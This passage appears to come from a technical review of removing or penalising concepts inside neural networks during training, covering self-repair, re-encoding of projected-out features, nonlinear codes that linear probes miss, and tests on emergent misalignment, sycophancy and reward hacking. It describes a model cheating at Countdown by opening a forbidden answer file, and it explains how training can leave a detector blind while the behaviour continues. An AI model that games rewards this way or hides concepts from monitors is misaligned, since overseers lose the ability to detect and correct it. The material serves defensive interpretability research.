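The counterweight contributes −1.0 to the correct answer at full signal and +0.5 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both conditions, and its contribution rises by 1.5 because its input changes. Someone who saw only these two conditions might think a dormant backup had switched on. The relay's contribution falls by 1.5 when the signal is lost, which adds to the damage.

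A counterweight can soften the effect of an ablation without changing sign. If own were −2 instead of 0.5, the same counterweight would oppose the answer by 3.5 at full signal and by 2 with no signal, which is still a change of 1.5.

### The evidence for the straight line

Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to choose candidate components, which were neurons and attention directions whose outputs make words such as "true", "false", "wrong" and "lie", in any language, more or less likely. They then tested which of these affected the verdict. The table below shows the results for each model's core and one prominent counterweight. Margins and contributions are in logits, summed over true and false statements.

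| Model | Core neurons | Verdict margin, intact | Margin lost when the core is reversed | Counterweight's contribution, intact | Counterweight's contribution, core reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 52.7% | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 53.9% | −2.14 | +1.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 54.9% | −5.74 | −1.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 56.6% | −1.52 | +0.07 |

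Reversing the signal from the core's one or two neurons (λ = −1), rather than just removing it, thus eliminates more than half of the verdict margin. All four counterweights oppose the correct verdict in the intact model. According to the fitted lines, they still oppose it at λ = 0, so removing the signal would weaken their opposition but not turn it into support. Some smaller counterweights do switch to supporting it by λ = 0, as in the invented example.

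The amount of compensation varies widely between models. In Gemma, with the core reversed, the single neuron in the table made up for 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, it made almost no difference. In Qwen, the counterweight still reduced the margin.

Across the four models, the core's signal could reach 81 of the candidate directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The other 13 were inconclusive, because a component may be connected to the core even if its slope is too small to detect. The high share of counterweights may not hold for a model's components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected candidates by the words they affect.

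A reliable slope shows that a component responds to the core, but the response may not be a straight line. To check this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines predicted the new ones better, as did fitting a curve, so the true response bends slightly. It is still smooth and roughly proportional, which counts against the idea that components stay inactive until the signal is lost and then suddenly switch on.

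A later component's weights partly predict how strongly it responds. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core adds to the residual stream with the weights through which each later component reads the stream. Components whose reading weights aligned more closely with the core's vector tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. A developer can therefore make a rough list of components likely to respond before running any ablation. The measure ignores sign, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it misses influence that travels through attention patterns.

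The four models already had the counterweights before instruction training. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights that were checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads. The two results are compatible because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

### Back to the backup heads

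Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 Small and the name-completion task, for which other researchers had already identified the relevant heads. They varied the signal from two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of these were backup name movers. The strongest was one of the negative name movers, with a slope of −0.89, about seven times the size of the next largest.

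The other negative name mover's response fell and then rose, which at first seemed not to follow the law. This head received much of the signal through the first negative name mover, which was changing at the same time. When the researchers controlled the first negative name mover along with the two name movers, the other's response became close to a straight line.

On this evidence, the backup heads were already responding to the name movers in the intact model, and ablation made the response visible. This challenges Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have one explanation, but it doesn't settle the question for language models in general, because the four larger models performed only one task, with a one-word answer. The law applies only to doses between −1 and 1, because responses level off when the signal goes beyond its natural range. Setting a neuron to zero can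 easily fall outside that range, as in the example above. Ahmad and colleagues also don't rule out that some components are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

### What this means for silencing during training

Removing one component at a time can underestimate a component's importance. Suppose component A adds 2.0 to the logit of an unwanted answer, but when A is removed, a counterweight makes up for 1.5 of that, so the logit falls by only 0.5. Component B adds only 0.8, but nothing compensates for its removal, so the logit falls by the full 0.8. A developer choosing targets by ablation would rank B above A.

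The ranking is often more robust than this example suggests. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. A developer is most likely to choose wrongly in borderline cases. Comparing each component's direct effect with the full effect of removing it would help identify these cases, since a large gap between the two is a sign of compensation.

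Removing several components together can also show effects that removing them one at a time misses. In Gemma, reversing both core neurons changed the opposing components' contributions by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 for reversing each one alone. When only one is reversed, the other still supplies later components with part of the signal.

Compensation may also affect training, though this is an inference, because none of these experiments trained a model with a component silenced. If a developer projects out a direction during fine-tuning, later components respond in the first forward pass, so the first weight update starts from a model that has already partly compensated. If some of those components counteracted the unwanted behaviour, they now do so less, and any other source of the behaviour has more effect than it would in the intact model.

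It is unclear whether this compensation makes the behaviour easier to rebuild. Less of the behaviour is missing, so training data that reward it would produce a smaller error and a weaker training signal to restore it. But the compensating components are already active, so training could strengthen them instead of rebuilding the behaviour from scratch.

The size of the effect should depend on the method and the behaviour. Pruning and projection can trigger compensation at once, whereas latent blocking and the reliance penalty do not change the forward pass. In emergent misalignment, other components may have little to compensate for at the start of fine-tuning, because the unwanted behaviour has not yet developed.

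In a model that has already become misaligned, self-repair could be one reason why Nadaf's projection at generation removed only part of the misalignment, since later layers could still compensate for it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why refusals partly recover after a researcher removes a model's refusal direction, but they did not test it.

The slopes measured before fine-tuning may also change, because they depend on the weights. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the name-completion task through the original training of several Pythia models. Heads that copy the repeated name developed before the head that suppresses it, and in between, the models preferred the wrong name. The 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, then recovered with further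 training. A developer who relies on a counterweight to restrain a behaviour would therefore need to measure that counterweight again during fine-tuning.

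## How continued training rebuilds a removed concept

Unlike self-repair, further training changes the weights. If training continues while a developer keeps a component silenced, the removed concept may return along a different direction, which is called re-encoding. Fel and colleagues derive re-encoding in the two-layer linear model mentioned earlier, which is small enough to work through by hand, and then look for it in a toy network and an image classifier.

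### A two-layer linear model

The model receives useful "core" features, simplified here to a single feature, x_c, and one unwanted feature, x_u. In the résumé screener, x_c could be experience and x_u gender.

An encoder with weight matrix W turns the input x = (x_c, x_u) into an activation z = Wx. A fixed projection P removes the direction that carries x_u, leaving h = Pz. The head, a vector of weights w, then produces the output

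ŷ = w · h.

Let y be the correct answer, δ = ŷ − y the error on one example, and η the learning rate. If training minimises half the squared error, each step changes the encoder and the head by

ΔW = −η (Pw) E(δx)ᵀ

Δw = −η PW E(δx),

where E means the average over the training examples. E(δx) has one entry per input feature, which measures how strongly the error goes along with that feature. The entry is zero if changing the model's use of the feature slightly would not reduce the error.

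Both updates contain P, which is why the weights along the removed direction stay frozen, as described earlier.

The rest of the encoder can still change. The update adds a multiple of Pw, the part of the head that survives the projection, to every column of W, including the column for x_u. The head can't use the core feature without Pw. Training therefore encodes x_u along a direction that already affects the output.

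### One step by hand

Suppose the correct answer is y = x_c + 0.5x_u, where x_c and x_u are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder is the identity, so z = (x_c, x_u), and the head's weights are (1, 0.5), so the model makes no errors. The developer then projects out the second coordinate of z and continues training with a learning rate of 0.1.

- The activation after projection is h = (x_c, 0), so the output is x_c and the error is −0.5x_u.
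- This error has no correlation with x_c. Its average product with x_u is −0.5, so E(δx) = (0, −0.5).
- The surviving part of the head is Pw = (1, 0).
- The encoder's column for x_u therefore changes by −0.1 × (−0.5) × (1, 0) = (0.05, 0).

The first coordinate of the activation and the output are now both x_c + 0.05x_u. At the next step, the error is −0.45x_u, so the update adds 0.045 to the weight, bringing it to 0.095. The head barely changes in these two steps.

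The output regains about two-thirds of its old dependence on x_u after 10 steps and about 90% after 20. The projection still removes the second coordinate completely, but the output can now depend on x_u without it.

Removing the projection at this point would make the problem worse, because the old route is intact. The output would receive roughly 0.5x_u through the old route and another 0.5x_u through the new one, so it would depend on x_u about twice as strongly as the original model's output did.

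### What sets the speed

In this model, the first step restores

η × ‖Pw‖² × β

of the output's dependence on x_u, where β is the dependence that the projection removed. In the example, this is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The formula does not depend on any trace of the concept surviving the projection. Fel and colleagues found that when a projection misses part of the concept, the rebuild starts further along but proceeds at almost the same speed. If the rebuild had to grow from leftover traces, a cleaner removal would slow it down.

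The speed of rebuilding depends on two things the developer may not be able to change: the size of the surviving part of the head and the correlation between the error and the concept. The surviving part has to stay large because the model reads its useful features through it. The error correlates with the concept because using the concept lowers the training loss. If it didn't, the concept's entry in E(δx) would be zero and this pressure to rebuild the concept would disappear.

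A probe does not measure this pressure, but Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They studied the original training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. For each of 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, they found the directions that a probe used. They then calculated how much of the gradient of the training error lay along those directions, compared with random directions and a control task.

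For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, the gradient concentrated on the concept before the probe's score rose fastest. For some concepts, it did so again much later, after the score had levelled off. This suggests that a steady probe score does not reliably show whether training is still acting on a concept. The researchers did not remove any concepts, so these results are only indirect evidence about rebuilding.

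Other features can partly compensate for a removed one. Suppose the removed feature x_u has a correlation of ρ with a core feature. Training can then reduce the error by rebuilding x_u or by relying more on the core feature, and at first it does both. Later it shifts the weight back to x_u, which fits the data better. A developer who stops training before this shift keeps part of the benefit of removing x_u.

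Fel and colleagues calculate the best stopping point for a simplified version of the model. At ρ = 0.95, training to that point removes 98% of the extra error that the projection caused but restores only 53% of the model's reliance on x_u. With independent features, the same reduction in error would have restored about 86% of the reliance. The difference is much smaller at ρ = 0.5, where their formula gives 62%, compared with 67% for independent features at an equal reduction in error. If training runs to convergence, all of the reliance returns in every case.

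### Why a second removal does more damage

Once the concept has returned, the developer might look for its new direction and project that out as well. In the worked example, this would remove both concepts, because the only coordinate left is the first, which now holds a mixture of x_c and x_u. The cosine similarity between the two concepts' directions rose from 0 in the original model to 1 in the space left after the first projection.

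A larger model has more core features and more directions left, so a second projection would not delete everything. But the new encoding lies along Pw, the combination of core features that the output uses, and removing that direction does far more harm than removing a random one.

Fel and colleagues call this entanglement. The entanglement is worst soon after the rebuild. As training continues, the head keeps changing, and the core and unwanted directions slowly move apart.

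### Rebuilding in a residual network

In the two-layer model, only the encoder can rebuild the concept. A network with a residual stream has many more places to do it.

Suppose the developer puts the projection after the tenth block. The gradient comes back through the projection and reaches the residual stream at that point. Every earlier block added its output directly to this stream, so the stream carries the gradient back to each of them unchanged, along with other versions that pass through the blocks in between. For two intervening blocks, the factor that multiplies the gradient on its way back is the transpose of

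(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁,

where J₁ and J₂ describe how each block's output responds to its input. The I is the direct path.

Training therefore pushes all ten blocks to write the concept along a surviving direction that the later layers read. Any block whose input contains the concept can do this, and in a language model, attention can also bring the concept in from another token. Freezing the last block before the projection would not prevent the rebuild, because the nine earlier blocks could still do it.

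### Refitting the projection

A developer can try to keep the concept removed by recalculating its direction every K training steps and projecting out the latest one. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with six core features and one unwanted feature. The network predicts a yes-or-no label that depends on all seven. Its residual stream has 32 dimensions, with one MLP block before the projection and one after it. They first trained the network normally, then for 6,000 more steps with the projection.

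The next table gives results from one run at each setting. A probe's R², from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in x_u that the probe predicts. The last column gives the network's accuracy immediately after a fresh projection. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with all the features and 65.2% without x_u.

| Refit interval | Linear probe, R² | Accuracy after a fresh projection |
|---|---|---|
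| 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 50% |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 80% |

When refits are slow, the network can rebuild a linear encoding of the concept before the next one. The probe finds this encoding easily, and a new projection removes it. But accuracy then falls to chance, well below the 65.2% that the core features alone would allow, so the projection must also be removing core features, as expected if they are entangled with the concept.

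With frequent refits, the network still relies on the concept about as much as before, through an encoding that the projection does not affect. It gets 80% right after a fresh projection, which it could not do without x_u. A linear probe finds almost nothing, but a small MLP probe recovers x_u from the same activations with an R² of 0.99.

The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not reliable. Fel and colleagues ran a similar experiment five times, refitting every 20 steps, and got a different result. For the first 500 steps, the network rebuilt a linear encoding after each refit. Then the nonlinear encoding took over. By step 800, accuracy after a fresh projection was within a point of the best possible in all five runs. By the end, a linear probe's R² was 0.12–0.27 just before each refit, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.95–0.96. Since a 20-step interval was slow in one experiment and frequent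 in the other, developers could not use these results to choose a safe value of K.

Five further runs without refitting showed how entanglement changes over time. A linear probe could read x_u perfectly by step 100. Applying a fresh projection in the first 1,000 steps cut accuracy to 42–56%, below the 60.8% achievable from the core features alone. In the last 2,000 steps, it cut accuracy only to 57–60%, so most of that shortfall had disappeared.

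### A code that linear probes miss

The nonlinear encoding is approximately the product of the unwanted feature, x_u, and a core feature, c. Suppose the network stores p = x_u × c, where x_u and c are each either 1 or −1, independently of each other.

| x_u | c | p = x_u × c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

p averages 0 whether x_u is 1 or −1, so the difference of means is zero and a projection based on it removes nothing. A linear probe also fails, because no weighted sum of p and c correlates with x_u. But p times c equals x_u in every row, so any later computation that can multiply them recovers the concept perfectly.

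An ordinary network layer produces such products without any special design. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron that adds x_u to a core value of 2 or −2 and then applies ReLU:

- With a core value of 2, the neuron outputs 3 when x_u is 1, and 1 when x_u is −1.
- With a core value of −2, it outputs 0 in both cases.

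Raising x_u from −1 to 1 therefore raises the output by 2 in the first case and by 0 in the second. The projection removes the average rise of 1, which is the linear part. This leaves a rise of 1 when the core value is positive and a fall of 1 when it is negative. The core value now determines the sign of x_u's effect, just as c does in the table.

In the trained toy network, the products of x_u and weighted sums of the core features, scaled by the size of the whole input, explained 92–94% of the variation in this code.

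A nonlinear code for x_u exists even before training. After the linear encoding was projected out of an untrained network, a nonlinear probe could still read x_u with an R² of about 0.95. Training with frequent refits increased this code from about 8% to about 28% of the activation's size, and the block after the projection learned to use it.

Ordinary text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or passages, also retain such information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) applied LEACE, the linear erasure method described earlier, to fixed embeddings and then trained nonlinear probes on the result. The probes still distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 96.3% accuracy, identified the gender of the person in a biography with 98.6% accuracy, and distinguished African-American English from Standard American English in tweets with 84.5% accuracy.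 Guessing would give 50–54% in all three cases.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method looks for a projection that makes the groups' entire distributions match, not just their averages. On the biographies, it could reduce the probe's accuracy on gender to 59.7%, but it had to discard 518 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80% to 70%, whereas LEACE had left it almost unchanged.

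### Why the code needs a nonlinear reader

A linear head can't use the product code, and a linear probe can't read it, because any weighted sum of the code has zero correlation with x_u. Training therefore can't reduce the error by increasing that sum's weight in the output.

Fel and colleagues tested this by removing the block that follows the projection, so that a linear head read the activations directly. With refits every 20 steps, accuracy fell to about 50% within 600 steps and stayed there. The head could not switch to the product code, so it depended on the network rebuilding the linear encoding, and each refit removed that encoding along with some of the core features. In a run with refits every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe could still read x_u with an R² of 0.93, so the concept was present, but the output could not use it and the network's answers were no better than guesses.

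The need for a nonlinear reader also explains why the product code appears later than the linear rebuild. The head already reads along Pw, so a linear encoding helps as soon as it appears. A stronger product code is of little use until a later layer learns to read it, and that layer gains little from learning to do so while the code is weak. The product code therefore grows slowly at first, but each refit deletes the linear encoding and leaves the product code, so over many refits the product code can overtake the linear encoding.

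Most interventions in language models have nonlinear layers after them, so continued training can rebuild the concept this way. If a linear probe fails to find the concept, a developer can check whether the model still uses it by applying a fresh projection and measuring the model's behaviour. If accuracy remains higher than a model could reach without the concept, the concept is in use. That limit is easy to calculate for a toy task, but for a real one the developer would have to estimate it, perhaps by training on data that lacks the concept.

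### The Waterbirds experiments

Fel and colleagues looked for the same effects in the Waterbirds classifier described earlier. All 2,066 training images show a bird on its usual background, while the test set shows each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that relies on the background scores poorly because it misclassifies waterbirds over land or landbirds over water.

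Ordinary training of all the layers of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Adding a penalty at the last layer for relying on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

Those results required updating the penalised direction every 100 steps. When Fel and colleagues kept the original direction throughout, worst-group accuracy still rose, but the difference between the average activations for water and land moved away from the penalised direction. The classifier was encoding the background along a direction the penalty did not cover.

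They then varied the update interval, averaging over ten runs. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. Each update sharply reduced the classifier's dependence on the background. With intervals of 500 or 5,000 steps, the dependence could grow back before the next update, and the updates caused larger temporary drops in accuracy. Each update suddenly penalises something the classifier has started to use, which raises the error and again pushes training to rebuild the dependence.

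Entanglement also appeared in a separate experiment, in which Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer and recalculated it at every training step. The cosine similarity between the background and bird directions rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2, and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older image model. By the formula given earlier, projecting out a direction with a similarity of 0.44 removes about 19% of the other direction's squared length. Erasing the background would therefore remove more and more of the information about the bird.

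### Levels at which a concept can still be read

If the original probe stops working, the concept may have moved, changed form or disappeared. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each changing more of the original probe than the last.

| Level | What the developer uses | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The concept along its old direction |
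| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | A product code |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | A concept that later layers have made linear again |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept in the image or text itself |

Success at level 5 is not evidence that the trained model still encodes the concept, because that success may come entirely from the separate model.

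Whether a concept appears to be erased depends on the type of probe and the layer tested. Fel and colleagues used LEACE during training to erase the image background (water or land) at DINOv2's ninth layer. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random water image above a random land image (0.5 is guessing). The original probe scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, so the background was almost gone by these measures. But a nonlinear probe at the same layer scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again two layers later.

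LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the activations still varied in different patterns around those averages. Similarly, in the earlier table, the averages of p and c are the same for both values of x_u, but p and c always match when x_u is 1 and always differ when it is −1.

Some of the background information that the nonlinear probe found may have been in this form from the start, as it was in the text embeddings, so the probe's success does not prove that training moved it there. The recovery two layers later is more worrying, because it means the layers closer to the decision received the background in a form they could easily use. At the ninth layer, the classifiers trained with LEACE or projection also had lower worst-group accuracy than those trained with the reliance penalties, which reached 85.9% to 93.8%. The original probe continued to work almost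 perfectly under the reliance penalties.

At the last layer, one penalty did remove much of the background from the activations. This penalty, described earlier, multiplies the output's sensitivity to the concept by the amount of the concept present. With regular updates, the average activations for waterbirds over water and over land merged, as did those for landbirds. The scores of new linear and nonlinear probes both fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and the nonlinear probe never scored more than 0.02 higher. A hidden product code would have produced a larger gap between the two probes, so the information itself was probably disappearing, though a score of 0.84 means a good deal of it remained.

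A version that penalises only the output's sensitivity left the averages separate and the background readable. The outcome also depended on the model. The penalty that erased the background from DINOv2 left it readable by a linear probe in ResNet-50. Erasure might suit a developer who wants the concept gone, but it would remove the signal for one who planned to monitor it.

### Why frequent updates helped in one case and failed in the other

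Updating the direction often improved the image classifier, but in the toy network it led to a code that the projection could not remove. The training data most likely explains the difference. In the toy network, x_u carries information that no other feature has, so the error stays high until the network learns to use it. If the projection blocks the linear code, training continues to favour developing another. In Waterbirds, the bird alone is enough to predict every label, so once the classifier has learned to use the bird, little error remains to make it relearn the background.

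The interventions also differ. The toy network's projection deletes the linear encoding, while the penalty in Waterbirds discourages the output from depending on it. The Waterbirds runs with an update every 50 steps lasted only 250 steps, whereas the product code took more than 500 steps to take over in the five toy runs. Steps in such different networks are not directly comparable, but a longer Waterbirds run might have given a worse result. The improvement to 95% is still real for the period tested, because changing the background behind each bird would reveal any reliance on the background, linear or not.

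Before relying on frequent updates, a developer should therefore ask whether the model can fit its training data without the concept. Like the toy network, a résumé screener trained on past decisions that favoured one gender cannot, because gender helps to predict those decisions even after accounting for experience. The bad financial advice case is closer to Waterbirds, at least over one epoch, since latent blocking let the model learn the advice without most of the broader misalignment.

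## Tests in language models: when the behaviour returned and when it did not

The financial model's broad misalignment came back when training continued past one epoch, even though the penalty was still in force, so this case looks less like Waterbirds. Experiments on sycophancy, cheating and harmful answers had better results, although the models from the harmful-answer experiments refused too much.

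### Latent blocking over several epochs

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model on the same 5,900 financial examples for several epochs and kept the penalty on the original 20 latents throughout. They held the learning rate constant at half its previous starting value, so that the first epoch would change the weights about as much as the earlier one-epoch run had.

Misaligned answers gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32% of the answers to the 29 test prompts were misaligned. In the one-epoch experiment, the rate was 21% with a penalty a third as strong and 40% with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the protection was therefore gone by the end of the second epoch.

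L_block remained near zero for the whole run, so the 20 latents apparently stayed where the penalty held them. But training computes L_block only on the financial answers, so this isn't direct evidence of what the latents do on the general prompts where the misaligned answers appear.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, more than one of which could be true. The latents' meaning might have drifted, the later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or the 20 latents might never have covered every route to misalignment at layer 20.

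Drift is possible because the SAE stays fixed while the model changes. A latent that once promoted misalignment could come to do something else, and penalising it would then achieve nothing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked for this by measuring how accurately the SAE could rebuild the activations at layer 20 during training, and the accuracy held steady. This is weak evidence against drift, because an SAE can rebuild activations well even if later layers have started to use one of its latents differently. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the test only a sanity check. They also cite earlier findings that SAE features often keep their function when a base model goes through instruction training, which is a much larger change than two epochs of training on financial advice.

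The penalty sends no gradient to layers 21 to 32, so changes in those layers could explain why misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers and repeated the long runs, and misalignment still returned. This is strong evidence that the behaviour can return without any change in the later layers, though they may still contribute when they are free to change.

Two further experiments used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as both process the same text. These experiments copied activations from the original model into the model that had become misaligned again.

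In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied the activations of the prompt's tokens at a single layer, then let the model write its answer normally. Copying at layers before the twentieth reduced misalignment more than copying at later ones. They treat this as weak evidence that the cause lies in the earlier layers. But an early copy also changes the prompt's activations at every later layer, so it has more opportunities to affect the answer wherever the cause lies.

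In the other experiment, which gave a clearer result, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activation at layer 20 with the original model's for every token of the answer. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept their new weights, so those weights cannot produce the misalignment without the changed activations from earlier layers. However, the replacement affects everything the first 20 layers contribute to those tokens, probably including much of what they learned about giving bad financial advice. The result shows that the cause lies at or before layer 20, but not which features are responsible.

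### Why incomplete coverage fits best

If the 20 latents left some routes open, a new search should find other latents that can drive the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their selection procedure on the model that had become misaligned again. The 20 best new latents averaged 14 points on the combined steering score, compared with 24 for the original set. Part of the gap may arise because this model had less misalignment for steering to remove. The search shows that layer 20 still contains features that can drive the behaviour, but not that training used them.

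In the most direct test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined latents from the original search and the new one into a set of 100, then repeated the training runs with this set over several epochs. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 latents at each penalty strength and stage of training they compared, but the larger set only partly restored the protection.

This supports incomplete coverage, but the larger set has five times as many latents as well as including the newly discovered ones. Larger sets also generally suppressed more misalignment in the one-epoch experiments. A better control would be another set of 100 latents that passed the same steering tests but came only from models trained without the penalty.

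Even so, incomplete coverage explains the results better than the alternatives. It explains why misalignment returned with the later layers frozen, why patching at layer 20 succeeded, and why penalising more latents helped. Drift could also explain the first two results, so the case against drift rests mainly on the weaker reconstruction test. The unblocked routes may include directions that the SAE represents poorly, and penalising more latents from the same SAE would not block those.

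The re-encoding theory also requires the training data to keep rewarding the blocked behaviour, and there is some evidence that bad-advice data does. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn a narrow form of misalignment if training adds a KL divergence penalty, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. But the general form reaches a lower training loss and is more robust to disturbances. A model that has learned only to give bad financial advice may therefore still be able to lower its loss by becoming broadly misaligned. This advantage is small and may not matter within one epoch, but a second epoch gives it more time to take effect.

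### Sycophancy in preference training

In the sycophancy experiments, the unwanted behaviour also comes from data that hardly seem to contain it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied why OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during DPO. In each training pair, the preferred reply came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected reply from one with 0.6 billion. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on the contrast between their replies seems to pass this difference on to OLMo 3, even when the replies have nothing to do with giving in to a user.

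Researchers measure sycophancy by asking the model a multiple-choice question, objecting to its answer, and recording how often it changes it. Fel and colleagues found that a judge model labelled fewer than 1% of the training replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. The training data had roughly 125,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and removing 30,000 chosen with a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly.

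The reliance penalty described earlier worked much better. With it, OLMo-3-7B was about as sycophantic after one epoch of DPO as before, and kept almost all of the usual improvement on six benchmarks. It also fitted the preference pairs about as well as a model trained without the penalty. The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with strengths between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the 32B model, because ordinary DPO had made it only a little more sycophantic.

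Preventative steering worked moderately well. Changing the rewards, or adding prompts that asked for sycophancy during training, had much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Sycophancy fell, but the model also learned less of what DPO was meant to teach.

The form of the reliance penalty mattered. Versions that added random noise along the direction, or swapped its value between examples, failed here, although both had worked on Waterbirds. Fel and colleagues suspect that these versions need examples in which the behaviour is visible.

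The sycophancy direction moved somewhat during training. Fel and colleagues tested how well the original direction could separate paired replies that either gave in to the user or held firm, and its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly trained linear probe scored 1 throughout, but this test was easy because the replies came from ten templates, with phrases such as "I stand corrected" or "I stand by my answer". Subtler forms of sycophancy might be harder to detect.

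The language models showed little sign of the entanglement seen in the image models. The cosine similarity between the sycophancy direction and the average difference between preferred and rejected replies stayed below 0.1, so projecting out one would remove less than 1% of the other's squared length.

Fel and colleagues then looked for the layers where the penalty had its effect. They took a model trained with ordinary DPO and replaced some of its layers with the corresponding ones from the penalised model. Replacing five consecutive layers ending at or just after the penalised layer recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points. Replacing a single layer recovered at most 20%, and replacing any single layer after the penalised one recovered nothing.

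These swaps suggest that the reliance penalty mostly changed what the earlier layers send to the later ones, although its stated purpose was to change how the later layers use the concept. The earlier layers still encode sycophancy in a readable form, so the penalty did not simply erase it there.

### Cheating on an arithmetic game

Fel and colleagues also tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. The exact number is in a file called target.txt, which the instructions forbid the model to open.

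A correct solution on attempt n earns 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earns nothing. The model can earn the full reward of 1 by opening the file. It can also do so without cheating, because the target is always the lowest number in the range, though this isn't in the prompt. An "honest" solution may therefore depend on noticing a flaw in the game, which is within the rules.

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Fel and colleagues lowered the reward of any response whose activations pointed strongly along a cheating direction. At full strength, the new reward was

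r − 0.4s,

where r is the reward from the game and s is the number of standard deviations by which the response's cheating score exceeds its group's average. Suppose one response cheats, earns 1 and has s = 1.5. Its new reward is 0.4. An honest response that needs two attempts earns 0.9, and with s = −0.5 its new reward is 1.1. Training then favours the honest response even though it earned less in the game.

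This is a looser kind of silencing than projection or latent blocking. The model can use the cheating direction in any computation, but responses that activate it become less likely.

Without the penalty, the share of responses that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction made no difference. When the cheating direction was penalised, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96–98% by the end of the 150 updates. Discarding the responses that cheated, instead of penalising them, worked in only one of three runs.

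The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not been trained on. A forbidden file again contained the answer. The original model opened it in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% of puzzles and solved 1% honestly. The penalised models opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48–71% honestly.

The penalty shrinks when responses in a group earn similar rewards and vanishes when their rewards are equal. By the end of training, nearly every response solved the puzzle, so the penalty had probably weakened. Cheating stayed rare anyway, most likely because an honest solution now earned as much as a dishonest one.

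### Two ways to lower an internal score

Fel and colleagues compared two ways of training on the cheating score. In one, the score only changed the reward. In the other, the gradient also passed back through the score to the activations that produced it. Both prevented cheating. The original detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted and forbidden file requests, where guessing gives 0.5) started at 0.98. It fell to 0.57 after training with gradients through the score, compared with 0.87–0.90 when the score only changed the reward. A newly trained linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

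The reason is that the average score over a model's responses is

Σ p(y) s(y),

where p(y) is the probability of response y and s(y) is its internal score. Training can lower this sum by making high-scoring responses less likely, which changes p. It can also change the activations so that the same response gets a lower score, which changes s.

Suppose a model writes a bad response half the time. A detector scores the bad response 4 and the good one 0, so the average score is 2. If training cuts the probability of the bad response to 0.1, the average falls to 0.4. The behaviour has improved, and the detector still works because the bad response still scores 4. If training instead changes the activations so that the bad response scores 0, the average falls to 0, but the model writes the bad response as often as before and the detector can no longer distinguish it from the good one.

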